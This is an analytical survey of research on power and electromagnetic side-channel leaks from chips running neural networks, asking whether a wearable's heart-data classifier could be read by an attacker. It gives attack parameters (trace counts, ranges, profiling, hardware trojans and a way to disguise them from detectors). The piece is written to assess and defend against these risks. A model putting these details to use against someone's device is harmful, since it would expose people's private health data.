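Power and electromagnetic measurements also pick up electrical noise from the measuring equipment and the surroundings, as well as any other work the chip is doing. A power measurement at the supply captures the combined current of every circuit it feeds. According to *Randomized Switching SAR (RS-SAR) ADC Protections For Power And Electromagnetic Side Channel*, a small probe close to the chip can pick up mainly the circuits directly beneath it, so protections that smooth the supply current don't prevent this kind of measurement.

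Experiments by Brosch and colleagues show how much these effects matter. They simulated a single multiplier without noise and compared its power draw with the predictions for every possible value of a secret weight. The correct value gave a correlation of 1, while the best wrong value reached only about 0.2. On a real chip, the correct value reached about 0.79 and the best wrong one about 0.77. They could still identify the correct value, but they needed about 20,000 recordings.

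They also had to run the chip slowly. Circuit boards have capacitors next to the chip to keep its supply voltage steady, and these spread each burst of current over a longer time. At higher speeds, the bursts from neighbouring clock cycles overlap. The speed at which this becomes a problem depends on the device and the equipment, but a watch's processor would be running at its normal speed during an attack.

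An observer can't average out the noise in a heart reading, because the heart produces each reading only once. This protects the wearer mainly against weak leaks that an attacker would need many recordings to detect. If the signal is strong, a single recording can be enough. Jeong and colleagues decoded each sample from one conversion, without averaging. Timing can also still be measured through a good deal of noise, because an observer only has to see when an operation starts and ends, and a processor takes a whole number of clock cycles. Maji and colleagues count this as a main advantage of their approach over statistical methods.

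### Does parallel arithmetic help?

A simple microcontroller performs one multiplication at a time, and each shows up separately in the power trace. Specialised chips for neural networks perform many at once, which makes the individual operations hard to separate. Maji and colleagues therefore expected their timing methods to be very difficult to apply to such chips, though they thought more reference measurements might make it possible.

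Brosch and colleagues tested how much parallel arithmetic protects a network's weights. They built an FPGA circuit with an adjustable number of multipliers, which all multiplied the same input by different weights at the same time. An attacker who guesses one weight can predict the power draw of one multiplier, but the others add noise. In noise-free simulations, the correct guess stopped standing out at about 15 multipliers. On the real chip, eight were enough to hide the weights, even from an attacker with 100,000 recordings.

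This helps a company keep its model secret, but it is weaker evidence that the wearer's data is safe. All the multipliers in this circuit work on the same input, so the power draw of each one depends on it. The multipliers that hide each other's weights could therefore all be leaking information about the same heartbeat. Brosch and colleagues didn't try to recover inputs, but they found that loading the next input into the circuit affected the power traces more than storing the first multiplication result did.

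Liu and colleagues found the opposite effect for inputs. They built three versions of an image classifier on an FPGA, each doing a different amount of work in parallel, and trained a program to identify each image's class from the chip's emissions. Random guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time.

| Amount of parallel work | Images processed per second | Correct class identified from emissions |
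|---|---|---|
| Least | 241 | 26.6% |
| Medium | 1,531 | 39.2% |
| Most | 3,144 | 50.2% |

The results are compatible because the attackers have different goals. An attacker looking for a weight has to separate one multiplier's signal from its neighbours', while one looking for the class of an image only needs the chip's total emissions to differ between classes. Those differences may be larger when more circuits respond to the same image at once. Liu and colleagues did find that the least parallel version had weaker and noisier emissions, but they had to measure it at a different place on the chip, which may explain some of the gap.

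Leakage also depended on the type of circuit. Among the four versions with the medium amount of parallel work, the one that used only the FPGA's general-purpose logic leaked least, at 34.6%, while those that used specialised blocks for storage or arithmetic leaked between 38% and 40%. Liu and colleagues suggest that general-purpose logic may use less power and therefore emit less, but they haven't tested this.

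Faster and more complex processors can leak data too. Alhalawani and colleagues traced the leak from their Raspberry Pi 5 to the step where the language model scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible next one.

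## How could someone take the measurement?

Most experiments so far used bare circuit boards on a bench with the measuring equipment already attached, whereas a watch has a closed case and spends the day on someone's wrist. Researchers have published five ways to record a chip's power draw or emissions: on the supply line, with a near-field probe, through a charger, through the chip's own analog-to-digital converter (ADC), and through its own radio.

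Supply-line and probe measurements have worked on neural networks, but they need the closest access. Chargers, ADCs and radios can give an attacker access from further away or through software, but the main experiments with them identified web pages or recovered part or all of an encryption key. A key is an easier target than a heartbeat because an attacker can record the same key in use millions of times.

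### Wires and probes

Maji and colleagues measured current on the supply line by putting a small resistor between the power supply and the chip and recording the voltage across it. This is simple on a development board. On a watch, someone would have to open the case, find the right connection and insert a component into it. To record the owner's heartbeat, they would then have to return the watch with the recording equipment inside, running off the battery. Supply-line measurement is therefore most useful for profiling a copy of the watch.

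A near-field probe needs no wiring, but its range is short. *Screaming Channels* (Camurati, Poeplau and colleagues, 2018) reports that attacks on powerful chips such as PC processors work from less than a metre away, while attacks on low-power chips typically require a probe within millimetres of the exposed chip. The ADC test that MIT News described worked from slightly farther away, with the probe at 1 centimetre. Researchers have also recorded emissions from commercial smartwatches, but a wearer would probably notice a stranger holding a probe to their wrist.

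An Apple ECG takes only 30 seconds, but keeping the probe in position for that long would be hard. Liu and colleagues lost some accuracy just by remounting their equipment, and an arm moves much more than the equipment did.

### Chargers

Whoever controls a charger can measure how much power a device draws from it. Earlier researchers measured power through a USB cable to work out which web pages a phone was loading and to learn something about what was on its touch screen. La Cour, Afridi and Suh (2021), in *Wireless Charging Power Side-Channel Attacks*, used an iPhone 11 and a Google Pixel 4 to test whether wireless charging is too noisy for this, as some people expected.

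Researchers placed an iPhone and a Pixel on a wireless charger and had each phone load 20 popular web pages, 50 times each, while they recorded the current flowing into the charger. They then trained a neural network to recognise the pages from these recordings. On new recordings, it picked the right page 87% of the time for the iPhone and 95% for the Pixel, compared with 5% for random guessing. The recording circuit cost less than $30. The phone needed no malicious software, and its owner would have seen an ordinary charger.

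The method depends heavily on how full the battery is. A fairly empty battery draws as much current as the charger will supply, whatever the phone is doing. Once the battery is full, the charger supplies only what the phone is using at that moment, so the current reflects the phone's activity. On the iPhone 11, the neural network could not identify pages when the battery was below about 80%. It worked consistently from about 90% with a wireless charger and about 95% with a cable.

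A network trained on recordings from the iPhone did no better than guessing on recordings from the Pixel, and vice versa. When La Cour and colleagues tested the same iPhone again nine months later, accuracy was at best 22.5%, partly because the web pages had changed. A profile of a watch's heartbeat classifier might last longer, at least until the next software update, because the classifier doesn't change the way a news site does.

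La Cour and colleagues tested only phones. They suggest that a charger might be able to detect malicious software on a smartwatch or other small device with no connector, but they say this needs further study. An Apple Watch charger can't record the power draw of a live ECG, because people normally take the watch off to charge it and one of its two electrodes is on the back. A wearable that people could charge while wearing it would be more exposed.

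Even then, the measurements would probably be too coarse. A web page takes about four seconds to load, while the ECG classifier by Busia and colleagues finishes in 4.28 milliseconds. La Cour and colleagues' recording rate would yield about three samples in that time. These might show that a device had run a classifier, but they would reveal little about the numbers it had processed. La Cour and colleagues say it is an open question whether wireless charging can leak anything as detailed as a secret value.

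### The chip's own ADC

Jeong and colleagues recovered an ADC's readings from its supply current. Gnad, Krautter and Tahoori (2019), in *Leaky Noise*, investigated the opposite leak, from the processor into the ADC's readings. Many microcontrollers have a processor and an ADC on the same chip, with a shared power supply. When the processor draws a burst of current, the supply voltage dips slightly, which can shift the ADC's reading by a small amount. Some of the apparently random noise in sensor data therefore reflects what the processor was doing.

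An attacker who uses this effect only needs access to the sensor data, for example through an app with permission to read a sensor or a website that publishes the readings. They don't need measuring equipment or have to go near the device, and the wearer would see nothing unusual.

Gnad and colleagues tested four microcontroller boards of three types. On each board, one program encrypted messages while another collected ADC readings. They compared the readings for a fixed message with those for random messages, and found a statistical difference on every board in at least one configuration. In some configurations, the ADC reading never changed, so there was nothing to analyse.

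They then tried to recover a 16-byte key for AES, the most common standard for encrypting data. They recovered two of the bytes with 10 million traces, and up to six after they slowed the processor, turned off the software's usual speed optimisations and synchronised the ADC exactly with the encryption. The paper's abstract calls this a "full key recovery attack", but the results don't support that, because ten unknown bytes leave about a trillion trillion possible keys.

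The experiment also favoured the attacker because, in the successful attempts, the ADC was measuring a steady voltage instead of a sensor. In a real device, the noise would be added to a changing signal. Gnad and colleagues expect that this would only increase the number of traces an attacker needs. That may be true for a key, but collecting more traces doesn't help with a heartbeat.

The ADC's sampling rate is also a problem. In the AES experiments, the ADC sampled at hundreds to thousands of times the rate of the ECG recordings Busia and colleagues used. At the ECG rate, it would take only one or two readings during a whole inference.

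This method also gives nothing new to an attacker who wants an ECG, because anyone who can read the ADC channel that records the ECG already has it. The noise would matter only to someone with access to a less private sensor on the same chip. Gnad and colleagues raise this possibility for phones, where an app with microphone access might learn about the processor's other work, but they didn't test it. La Cour and colleagues cite a related experiment in which researchers identified the app running on a phone from its magnetometer, the sensor used for the compass, because the processor's activity affected the readings.

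### The chip's own radio

Camurati and colleagues extended the range of electromagnetic measurements from millimetres to metres. Many small wireless devices have a chip that combines a processor with a Bluetooth or Wi-Fi radio. Electrical noise from the processor can spread through the silicon to the transmitter, which amplifies it and broadcasts it with the intended signal. The radio only has to be on while the processor handles secret data, regardless of what the device is transmitting.

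They demonstrated this on a commercial Bluetooth chip that was encrypting data with AES. In a chamber that absorbs radio reflections and keeps out interference, they recovered the whole key from 10 metres away, using 130,000 traces for profiling and then 1,428 from the target. In an ordinary office with phones and Wi-Fi nearby, they recovered the key from 1 metre away, but needed 52,589 traces from the target.

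Each trace in these counts was an average of 500 recordings of the same encryption, so the attack at 10 metres required about 714,000 encryptions and the one in the office about 26 million. Camurati and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to collect just under 1,000 traces. At that pace, the office attack would have taken more than 13 hours, plus about 20 hours for profiling.

Averaging 500 recordings reduces random noise by a factor of about 22, but an attacker can't record the same heartbeat 500 times. The 10-metre result is therefore poor evidence that anyone could read an ECG from across a room. However, learning a label might not require as clean a signal as recovering a key.

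The radio was also easier to attack than a watch's would be. It transmitted on a single channel, whereas Bluetooth devices normally hop between channels, and it was on throughout the encryption. A watch's radio would transmit during little or none of the computation if the watch finished classifying an ECG before syncing with the phone, and during more of it if the watch streamed data while computing. The effect also varies between chips. Camurati and colleagues saw it in other products with the same chip and in a newer chip from the same manufacturer, but found only weak or unconfirmed signs of it in two chips from other companies.

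Manufacturers of wearables usually leave electromagnetic attacks out of their threat models. According to Camurati and colleagues, manufacturers reason that anyone close enough to measure the emissions could compromise the device in other ways. An attack that works from 10 metres weakens that argument, at least for encryption keys.

If a wearable encrypts its ECG recordings in software before sending them to an online service, someone who steals the key and copies the transmission could read the ECG exactly, without reconstructing it from emissions. However, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi connections often use a dedicated encryption circuit instead, and Camurati and colleagues failed to attack the one on their chip over the air.

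| Route | Access the attacker needs | Time with the target | What the wearer might notice | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply line | Inside the case | Time to open the watch, then as little as one reading | A missing or damaged watch | Inference on development boards |
| Near-field probe | Millimetres to about a centimetre from the chip | As little as one reading, after hours of profiling elsewhere | Someone holding a probe to their wrist | Inference on an FPGA and a Raspberry Pi; emissions from smartwatches |
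| Charger | Control of the charger or its power cable | Seconds for each web page, after profiling | Nothing unusual | Web pages on two phones |
| The chip's ADC | Sensor data, through an app or website | Millions of encryptions | Nothing unusual | Encryption on four microcontroller boards |
| The chip's radio | Up to 10 metres away, while the radio is transmitting | About 15 minutes to more than 13 hours, after profiling | Possibly an antenna nearby | Encryption on a Bluetooth chip |

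### What is a "low-power trojan"?

In the fitness-tracker scenario, the attacker collects recordings with "low-power trojans or EM probes". Maji and colleagues don't define "low-power trojan", which could mean either of two quite different things.

An added component could record the device's power draw. La Cour and colleagues cite a close example, a 2018 study in which Lifshits and colleagues fitted a phone with a battery that monitored its own output, and used the measurements to identify what the phone was doing. A component like this solves the attacker's main problem with a wearable, because it is already on the supply line whenever the owner takes an ECG. But it needs space, power and a way to get the recordings out, either by radio or by the attacker retrieving the device. A battery swapped in at a repair shop would work the same way, though it isn't strictly a hardware trojan, because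 the owner already has the device by then.

The term could also mean a circuit hidden in the chip that makes it leak more, which is the subject of most research on side-channel trojans. The circuit changes the chip's power draw in a way that depends on a secret, but it records nothing, so somebody still has to measure the power draw. For a watch, the attacker would have to tamper with the chip in advance and then also come near the wearer. The trojan would give them a stronger signal, which might let them use less sensitive equipment or measure from farther away.

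Maji and colleagues describe the trojan as collecting information, which fits a recording component better than a circuit that increases leakage. The research on real chips, though, mostly concerns circuits that increase leakage, so it does not prove that a hidden recorder is practical.

A malicious model can also leak its results through a chip that is not itself malicious. In *An Electromagnetic Covert Channel based on Neural Network Architecture*, Gu, Chen and colleagues made a malicious neural network signal its own results through the device's electromagnetic emissions. They demonstrated this on two edge-computing boards, neither of them a wearable.

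### From a 2009 idea to a working chip

Research on trojans that leak through power draw goes back to *Trojan Side Channels* (Lin, Kasper and colleagues, 2009). Many companies pay another company to manufacture the chips they design, which gives outsiders a chance to alter the design. Lin and colleagues proposed a trojan that hides a secret in small changes to the chip's power draw, because an inspector could find one that sent the secret through the chip's ordinary electrical connections. They also wanted only the person who built the trojan to be able to read the signal.

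They tested the idea on an FPGA running part of AES and recovered secret key information from 20,000 power traces. They did not test it on custom-made chips or test how easily an inspector could find the trojan, leaving both for later work.

Lin and colleagues assumed that the target had strong protection against side-channel attacks and used the trojan to get around it. That assumption makes sense for a bank card. An unprotected heartbeat classifier may leak enough information without a trojan, in which case an attacker would gain less from altering the chip.

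For *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2022) had a 65-nanometre chip made with four encryption circuits, each containing a trojan. Two ran AES and two ran Present, a simpler cipher for small devices. They assumed the attacker was one dishonest employee at the factory. Inserting the trojans took a little over an hour of computer time, not counting the time the employee would need to find the encryption circuits in somebody else's design.

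The trojans took up about 1% to 3% of the area set aside for each AES circuit, and 11% to 12% for the much smaller Present circuits. In simulations, their peak power draw ranged from 22 to 249 microwatts (millionths of a watt), or about 0.25% to 2.5% of what each encryption circuit drew when it was working. The attack succeeded on every chip tested. Perez and Pagliarini's *A Side-Channel Hardware Trojan in 65nm CMOS with 2µW precision* gives the number of packaged chips as 25, while the slides for the paper mention measurements on 28 samples.

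Power draws like these would be small for a watch, but not negligible. The health-monitoring chip by Machetti and colleagues draws less than 0.4 milliwatts while it collects ECG samples. The trojan in the slower AES circuit drew 20 to 32 microwatts, which would increase the chip's draw by at least 5% to 8%. When the chip runs a neural network, it draws around 8 milliwatts, so the increase would be 0.4% or less. The owner would be unlikely to notice either increase from the battery life.

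All of these trojans leaked encryption keys, as most trojans of this kind do. A trojan can leak a key slowly and repeatedly until the attacker has a clean copy. One second of a single ECG channel, at 256 samples a second and 16 bits a sample, contains 4,096 bits, or 32 times as many as a 128-bit AES key. A heartbeat label contains far less data than either. Still, the 65-nanometre chip shows only that a factory employee could add a circuit that leaks a small, fixed secret. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Perez and Pagliarini tried to leak somebody's heart rhythm as it happens, which would be a different task.

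### How would anyone find one?

Lin and colleagues list four ways to look for a malicious circuit, or trojan, in a chip. Ordinary testing checks whether the chip does its job, but a trojan may stay inactive until triggered. An inspector can scan the chip's layout optically but may miss a very small change. Physical measurements, such as power draw, can reveal the extra circuit, but they also vary among chips without a trojan. Designers can build a self-test into the chip, but an attacker who can alter the chip might alter the self-test too.

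Inspectors usually compare physical measurements of a suspect chip with those of a chip they trust, known as a golden chip. If the suspect chip draws more power for the same work, it may contain extra circuitry. To establish that a chip is trustworthy, an inspector can take it apart layer by layer. This is accurate but expensive, and it destroys the chip, so the inspector can be certain only about the one taken apart.

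Sometimes there is no trustworthy chip to compare with. Chip designers often buy parts of a design, such as a memory controller, from other companies. If one of these parts contains a trojan, every chip made from the design will contain it too, so comparison doesn't work well, as Khalid, Hasan and colleagues point out in *MacLeR* (2020).

Normal variation between chips can hide the extra power a trojan draws. In Perez and Pagliarini's fastest AES circuit, the trojan added about 4 microwatts to the simulated standby power, the power a circuit draws when nothing is switching. Across the real chips, that circuit's standby power averaged 744 microwatts and typically varied by 108 microwatts in either direction. An inspector who compared only standby power would have little chance of spotting the trojan. The trojan draws more power when it is active, but the inspector would have to measure at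 the right time and know which differences to look for.

#### Monitoring a chip while it runs

Checks can also continue after the device leaves the factory, which could catch a trojan that stays inactive during testing. MacLeR, a system by Khalid and colleagues, measures the power that different parts of a processor use as it executes instructions. A small neural network then classifies the pattern as normal or abnormal. The method relies on a trojan in one part of a chip disturbing the power draw of the parts that work with it.

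Khalid and colleagues tested MacLeR on a four-processor chip design with a standard collection of trojans. Its accuracy was 96.256%, about 10% better than that of an earlier machine-learning method. It needed little extra area or power, although the paper gives two sets of figures without reconciling them. The abstract gives the extra area as 0.025% of the chip and the extra power as less than 0.07%, while the summary of key results gives about 0.15% and less than 1%. Even the higher figures would be acceptable for a wearable, but the monitor also has a part outside the chip, and a watch has little spare room.

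If trojans are rare, most of the alarms from a monitor with 96% accuracy will be false. Suppose one watch in 10,000 contains a trojan, and the monitor is wrong 3.744% of the time, whether or not a watch contains one. In a batch of 10,000 watches, it would raise about 374 false alarms and probably one correct one. A manufacturer could repeat the test or investigate the alarms by other means, but a monitor that continuously checked every watch would need to be much more accurate. Khalid and colleagues found that accuracy fell by less than 1% on average when they simulated normal manufacturing differences, and by less than 9% when they added worst-case ageing.

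MacLeR is also designed for a different attacker from the one Perez and Pagliarini considered. Khalid and colleagues distrust the companies that supply parts of the design but assume that at least one part is trustworthy. A dishonest factory employee could in principle interfere with any part of the chip, including the monitor's own circuits. It's also unclear whether MacLeR would detect such a small trojan. In an initial experiment, the trojans changed the power draw for individual instructions and processor stages by 1% to 35%, and Khalid and colleagues note that some existing monitoring methods miss changes below 5%.

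An attacker who knows about a detector can also design a trojan to evade it. In *Evasive Hardware Trojan through Adversarial Power Trace*, Omidi, Khasawneh and Alouani (2024) disguised the power draw of several trojans. A different machine-learning detector caught more than 90% of these trojans before they were disguised and none afterwards.

### Trojans in real products

Omidi and colleagues give several examples to show that hardware trojans are a real danger. The security company F-Secure examined counterfeit Cisco network switches in 2020 and reported how they bypassed authentication. Bloomberg claimed in 2018 and 2021 that someone had compromised servers in the data centres of major companies, but others disputed this. Some also suspect that a trojan disabled a Syrian radar system before an air raid on a nuclear facility.

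None of these cases involves a wearable, and Omidi and colleagues don't describe any of them as leaking data through power draw or emissions. A compromised watch could still exist, because their list isn't a complete survey and a successful trojan would be hard to find. The evidence for the trojan in the fitness-tracker scenario comes from researchers who altered their own hardware, usually to leak an encryption key.

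## What have experiments recovered from running models?

Researchers have recovered photographs, spoken words and parts of a chatbot's replies from the power draw or emissions of running neural networks. They have also used these signals to identify the class of an image and to estimate whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Most of these networks classify images. The accuracy figures are hard to compare, because the attacker chooses among ten answers in one study and among 128,000 in another.

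### The first recovered images

In 2018, Wei and colleagues reconstructed pictures of handwritten digits from the power draw of an FPGA running a neural network. The digits came from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images also used in most later studies. One method used a power threshold to separate the light digit from the dark background, and another matched the measurements with stored power patterns for different pixel values. According to Maji and colleagues, the attack required every weight in the network's first layer. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) adds that it exploited one specific component of the circuit. Liu and colleagues point out that the recovered silhouettes suit white digits on black much better than colour photographs.

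Batina and colleagues wanted a more general method and tested it on two ordinary microcontrollers. They recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions and the weights. Once they knew the network, they could recover its inputs from a single trace, using the technique that needs at least about 40 neurons in the first layer. They could estimate an unknown number in a multiplication to within 0.01. An image with slightly wrong pixels is still recognisable, so an attack that partly fails can still reveal something private.

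Maji and colleagues then combined two of the timing leaks described earlier to recover five pictures exactly from the ATmega328P, the 8-bit processor on the Arduino Uno: a handwritten zero, a horse, a ship, a dog and a red car. If a pixel's value is 80, for example, the conversion time shows that it lies between 64 and 127, and the multiplication times show that its mantissa is 1.25, which leaves 80 as the only possible value. They also recovered the same five pictures from the division that some programs use to scale their inputs.

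Five pictures are too few to show how often the method fails, but it recovered all 3,072 colour values correctly in both the horse and the ship pictures. Maji and colleagues also copied a small digit-recognition network. They recovered its floating-point weights to within 1% and the weights of two simpler versions exactly.

The Cortex-M0+ and the custom RISC-V chip were much harder to attack because their conversion times revealed little or nothing. Maji and colleagues call input recovery from floating-point networks "difficult to perform" on both.

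Division could still leak inputs on the Cortex-M0+, but Maji and colleagues show no pictures recovered that way, and division did not leak inputs on the RISC-V chip. Exact recovery therefore worked on a hobby-board processor but was harder on two 32-bit designs, which are closer to what a current wearable is likely to contain.

### Reconstructing images and speech

Maji and colleagues could explain how each pixel leaked. Most later researchers skip that step and train a second neural network to turn traces into images or sounds.

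*Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes two experiments of this kind that Meyers carried out with colleagues. The attacker shares an FPGA with the victim, as two customers of a cloud service might, and measures voltage changes with sensors built into the attacker's part of the chip. A stranger would struggle to do this to someone's watch, but the experiments show how much information about the input the supply voltage can carry.

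In the first experiment, the attacker's network learned from traces of 60,000 known digits and then reconstructed 10,000 digits it had never seen. The researchers tested the reconstructions on the victim's classifier, which recognised 96.4% of them, compared with 98.7% of the original digits. For clothing images, it recognised 88% of the originals but at best 65% of the reconstructions.

This measure can overstate the attack's success. A network trained only on digits tends to produce digits, so it could output a typical 7 in place of the victim's handwritten 7 and still be counted as successful. The thesis therefore also compares the images directly, on a scale where 1 means identical. The reconstructed digits scored 0.62 on average, and the examples in the thesis look very much like the originals.

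The researchers also varied the conditions more than most. They prepared the attack on one board and tested it on another of the same type, with a freshly compiled circuit, in a climate chamber. Accuracy on the digits stayed above 94% from 0 °C to 70 °C. When they retrained the victim's network to have different weights and reused the old attack, accuracy was still 92.8%. An attacker might therefore be able to target a model tailored to one patient without having an exact copy of it. But both versions of this network were trained on the same digits, whereas a patient's model would be trained partly on that patient's data.

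Liu and colleagues write that this method relies on averaging several traces of the same input, which would rule it out for a heartbeat. They also found the method hard to reproduce with images more complicated than digits, because the attacker's network tended to produce the same few pictures.

The second Karlsruhe experiment partly answers the objection about averaging. It used 105,829 one-second audio clips from 2,618 speakers, with each clip containing one of 35 words. The victim's network received each clip as a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies present at each moment. It recognised the right word in 92.2% of the original clips and in 81.0% of those the researchers reconstructed from unaveraged traces. Averaging ten traces per clip raised the latter figure only to 81.5%. On a larger FPGA, averaging raised accuracy from 62.7% to 73.8%. A listener could understand the words reconstructed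 from either FPGA.

The researchers also tested words that the attacker had not profiled. They left five of the 35 words out of the training data, tested on all 35, and repeated this until every word had been left out once. Average accuracy was 74.4%. If accuracy on the 30 trained words stayed at about 81%, accuracy on the five left-out words must have been roughly 35%, compared with 2.9% for guessing.

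The attack worked much less well when the victim's network received the sound as a raw waveform. The best result was 35.8%, compared with the network's 86.1% accuracy on the original sounds. The attack recovered when each sound occurred and how loud it was, but not its individual frequencies. This result is arguably more relevant to ECGs, which are also waveforms. But an ECG is far simpler than these sounds, with a few hundred samples a second instead of 8,000, and the timing of its peaks is itself medical information.

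In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues (2026) recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a Google Coral Edge TPU from outside the chip and trained a network to reconstruct the images it was processing. They succeeded with several network designs. The Edge TPU is a commercial chip that performs many multiplications at once, and Maji and colleagues expected chips of this kind to be very difficult to attack with their timing methods. A trained network doesn't need to separate the individual operations, so parallel hardware seems to be less of an obstacle.

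### Identifying the class of an image

Liu and colleagues tried only to identify which of ten classes an image belonged to. They recorded the emissions of an FPGA and a Raspberry Pi 3 while each device classified digits or photographs. They recorded one trace per image, without averaging, and collected 10,000 traces for each set of digits or small photographs and 13,000 for a set of larger photographs. They used 90% of the traces for profiling and the rest for testing.

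| Device | Network | Images | Network's own accuracy | Class identified from emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | MLP | Digits | 84.2% | 45.6% |
| FPGA | MLP | Small photographs | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| FPGA | CNN3 | Digits | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| FPGA | LeNet5 | Digits | 86.4% | 74.5% |
| FPGA | SqueezeNet | Larger photographs | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| FPGA | ResNet18 | Digits | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| FPGA | ResNet18 | Small photographs | 94.1% | 89.4% |
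| Raspberry Pi 3 | LeNet5 | Small photographs | 72.4% | 96.3% |

In four of the eight cases, the attacker identified the image's class more often than the victim's network did. This can happen because the emissions come from all of the network's layers, and the earlier layers may have picked up useful information about the image even when the last layers get the class wrong.

A gap of 24 percentage points on the Raspberry Pi is harder to explain that way. Slow changes in temperature or background activity could have helped to identify the class if Liu and colleagues recorded all the dog images together and then all the ship images. They don't describe the order they used.

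A control experiment counts against this explanation, at least for the FPGA. When the recordings came from an untrained network of the same design processing the digits, the attack could no longer identify them. If the order of recording had revealed the digits, it would probably have done so here too. The paper doesn't report a similar control for the Raspberry Pi, so its 96.3% result deserves more caution than the FPGA results.

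Two different analyses suggested that most of the useful leakage came from the first convolution, which passes small grids of weights across the image and handles the input more directly than any other step. For one of the digit networks, 5,000 profiling traces were enough to reach 70% accuracy.

The researchers also tried to identify the network's answer instead of the true class. An attacker would want the answer to learn what a medical device had told its owner. For ResNet18, the most accurate network on photographs, they identified the answer 93.7% of the time with digits and 92.7% with photographs, slightly more often than the true class. For the simplest network, the figures were only 44.9% and 41.0%.

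### Recovering a language model's words

Liu and colleagues also made first measurements of a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a Raspberry Pi 5. Longer replies produced longer traces, so an observer could estimate the length of a reply. The researchers could statistically distinguish the emissions for the first parts of the words "Happiness" and "Sadness". They didn't try to recover a reply.

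Alhalawani and colleagues identified 50 mostly medical words with 97.2% accuracy, using Llama 3.2 1B on the same type of computer. They tested 18,113 traces, one for each attempt, and guessing would have been right 2% of the time. They profiled each word with about 1,700 traces, but an attacker could use fewer. Accuracy was 89.0% with 250 traces per word and 66.1% with 100.

These figures need a large qualification because the researchers changed only the word in the prompt, so the model performed an identical calculation each time it produced a given word. The test therefore showed that the attack could recognise, in a new and noisy trace, a calculation it had already seen many times. Liu and colleagues used a different image each time, which made their test harder in this respect and more like reading a heartbeat.

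The attack always chose one of the 50 words, even when the model had produced a different one. Its confidence was often as high for medical words it had not been trained on as for those it had, and lower for ordinary words. Alhalawani and colleagues argue that this confidence itself leaks information, because high confidence suggests that the conversation is about health even if the attacker gets the word wrong.

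Their second attack can in principle recover any word. Just before a language model outputs a token (a word or part of one), it computes a list of numbers, 2,048 in this model, that summarises the text so far. The researchers estimated these numbers from the emissions, then used the model's public weights to score all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. For the 50 profiled words, the correct token came first 94.3% of the time. This attack needed more preparation than the first. It recovered nothing with 250 traces of each word, and reached 64.6% with 500.

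The researchers then tested 25 words that they had left out of the training data. The correct token was among the 100 highest-scoring tokens in 67% of cases. Its median rank was 54th, and it was never in the top five. Narrowing 128,000 possibilities to 100 is a considerable leak, but the attacker still wouldn't know which of the 100 was right. They might learn the topic, though. In an earlier version of the attack, the guesses for "clinic" included "doctor" and "patient".

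A third attack used the same estimated numbers to reconstruct the user's prompt. The reconstruction included the correct keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. However, every prompt asked the model to say only "hello" followed by a keyword, so the keyword was almost all the private information in the prompt. The reconstructions usually expressed the request in different words, because Alhalawani and colleagues had kept the original wording out of the training data for the reconstruction. They didn't test a real question about someone's symptoms, which would contain much more information.

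### Detecting records in the training data

Sanjaya and Mishra tried to determine whether an image had been in a model's training data from a microcontroller's power draw alone. They tested 16 combinations of two network types, four image collections and two microcontrollers. They trained each network on only 2,000 images and averaged five power traces for each image tested. Averaging is reasonable in this attack because the attacker already has the image and can submit it repeatedly.

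They report their results as ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a score separates two groups. The attack gives each image a score, and a higher score means that the image is more likely to have been in the training data. If $s_{\text{in}}$ is the score of a randomly chosen training image and $s_{\text{out}}$ is the score of a randomly chosen image from outside, then, leaving ties aside:

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}})$$

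Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Sanjaya and Mishra's results ranged from 0.578 to 0.907. In the best case, the training image would get the higher score about 91 times out of 100.

This result is less alarming than it sounds because the network was a very poor classifier. It was right about 93.9% of its training images but only 19.0% of new ones, so it had largely memorised the answers. This made the attacker's job much easier, since a correct answer was itself a strong sign that an image was in the training data. When Sanjaya and Mishra used only images that the network classified correctly, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.685.

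Networks that classified new images accurately leaked far less. A digit classifier trained on 200 images identified about 70% of new digits correctly, and the attack scored 0.794. With 5,000 training images, accuracy rose to about 95% and the attack's score fell to 0.568. A company that trains its classifier on a large and varied set of patients therefore also protects those patients to some extent, even if its only goal is accuracy.

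Sanjaya and Mishra also report how many training images the attack finds if it may wrongly flag only 1% of other images. It finds about 20% for the network and microcontroller with the ROC-AUC of 0.907, and fewer than 5% in many of the other combinations. Suppose an attacker had the records of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom had taken part in a clinical study. At the rates for that network and microcontroller, the attack would correctly identify about 197 participants and wrongly flag 990 other people, so only about one in six of the people flagged would be participants. A ROC-AUC of 0.907 therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could be 91% sure about any one person.

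The power measurements also added little to what the network's outputs would have revealed. An existing attack that uses only the labels scored 0.896 on the same network, and one that uses the full list of probabilities scored 0.945. The power attack beat the label-only attack in 11 of the 16 combinations, usually by a modest margin. It would be most useful against a device that hides its results, but most heart monitors are designed to display them.

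### What made these attacks easier in the laboratory

The researchers had various kinds of help that an attacker in a café or a gym would lack.

| Experiment | Clock speed | How the researchers located the computation | Tested on a second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maji and colleagues, images | No change reported | Added signals | Not reported |
| Meyers, digits and clothing | Set by the FPGA design | Signals inside the FPGA | Yes |
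| Liu and colleagues, image classes | Lowered on the Raspberry Pi | The FPGA's own emissions; added signal on the Raspberry Pi | No, but they remounted the equipment |
| Alhalawani and colleagues, words | Fixed | Added signal | Not reported |
| Sanjaya and Mishra, training data | No change reported | A pattern in the power trace | Not reported |

A slower processor gives the measuring equipment more time to record each operation. Liu and colleagues slowed the Raspberry Pi 3 to 600 MHz only to suit their equipment, so an attacker with better equipment might not need to. Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's speed at 1,500 MHz, which also kept the traces comparable. Phones and smartwatches frequently change processor speed to save power, which stretches or shrinks the trace. Simple microcontrollers are slower. The two that Sanjaya and Mishra tested ran at 72 MHz and 32 MHz, so an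 attacker would have less trouble with speed on a basic fitness band than on a smartwatch.

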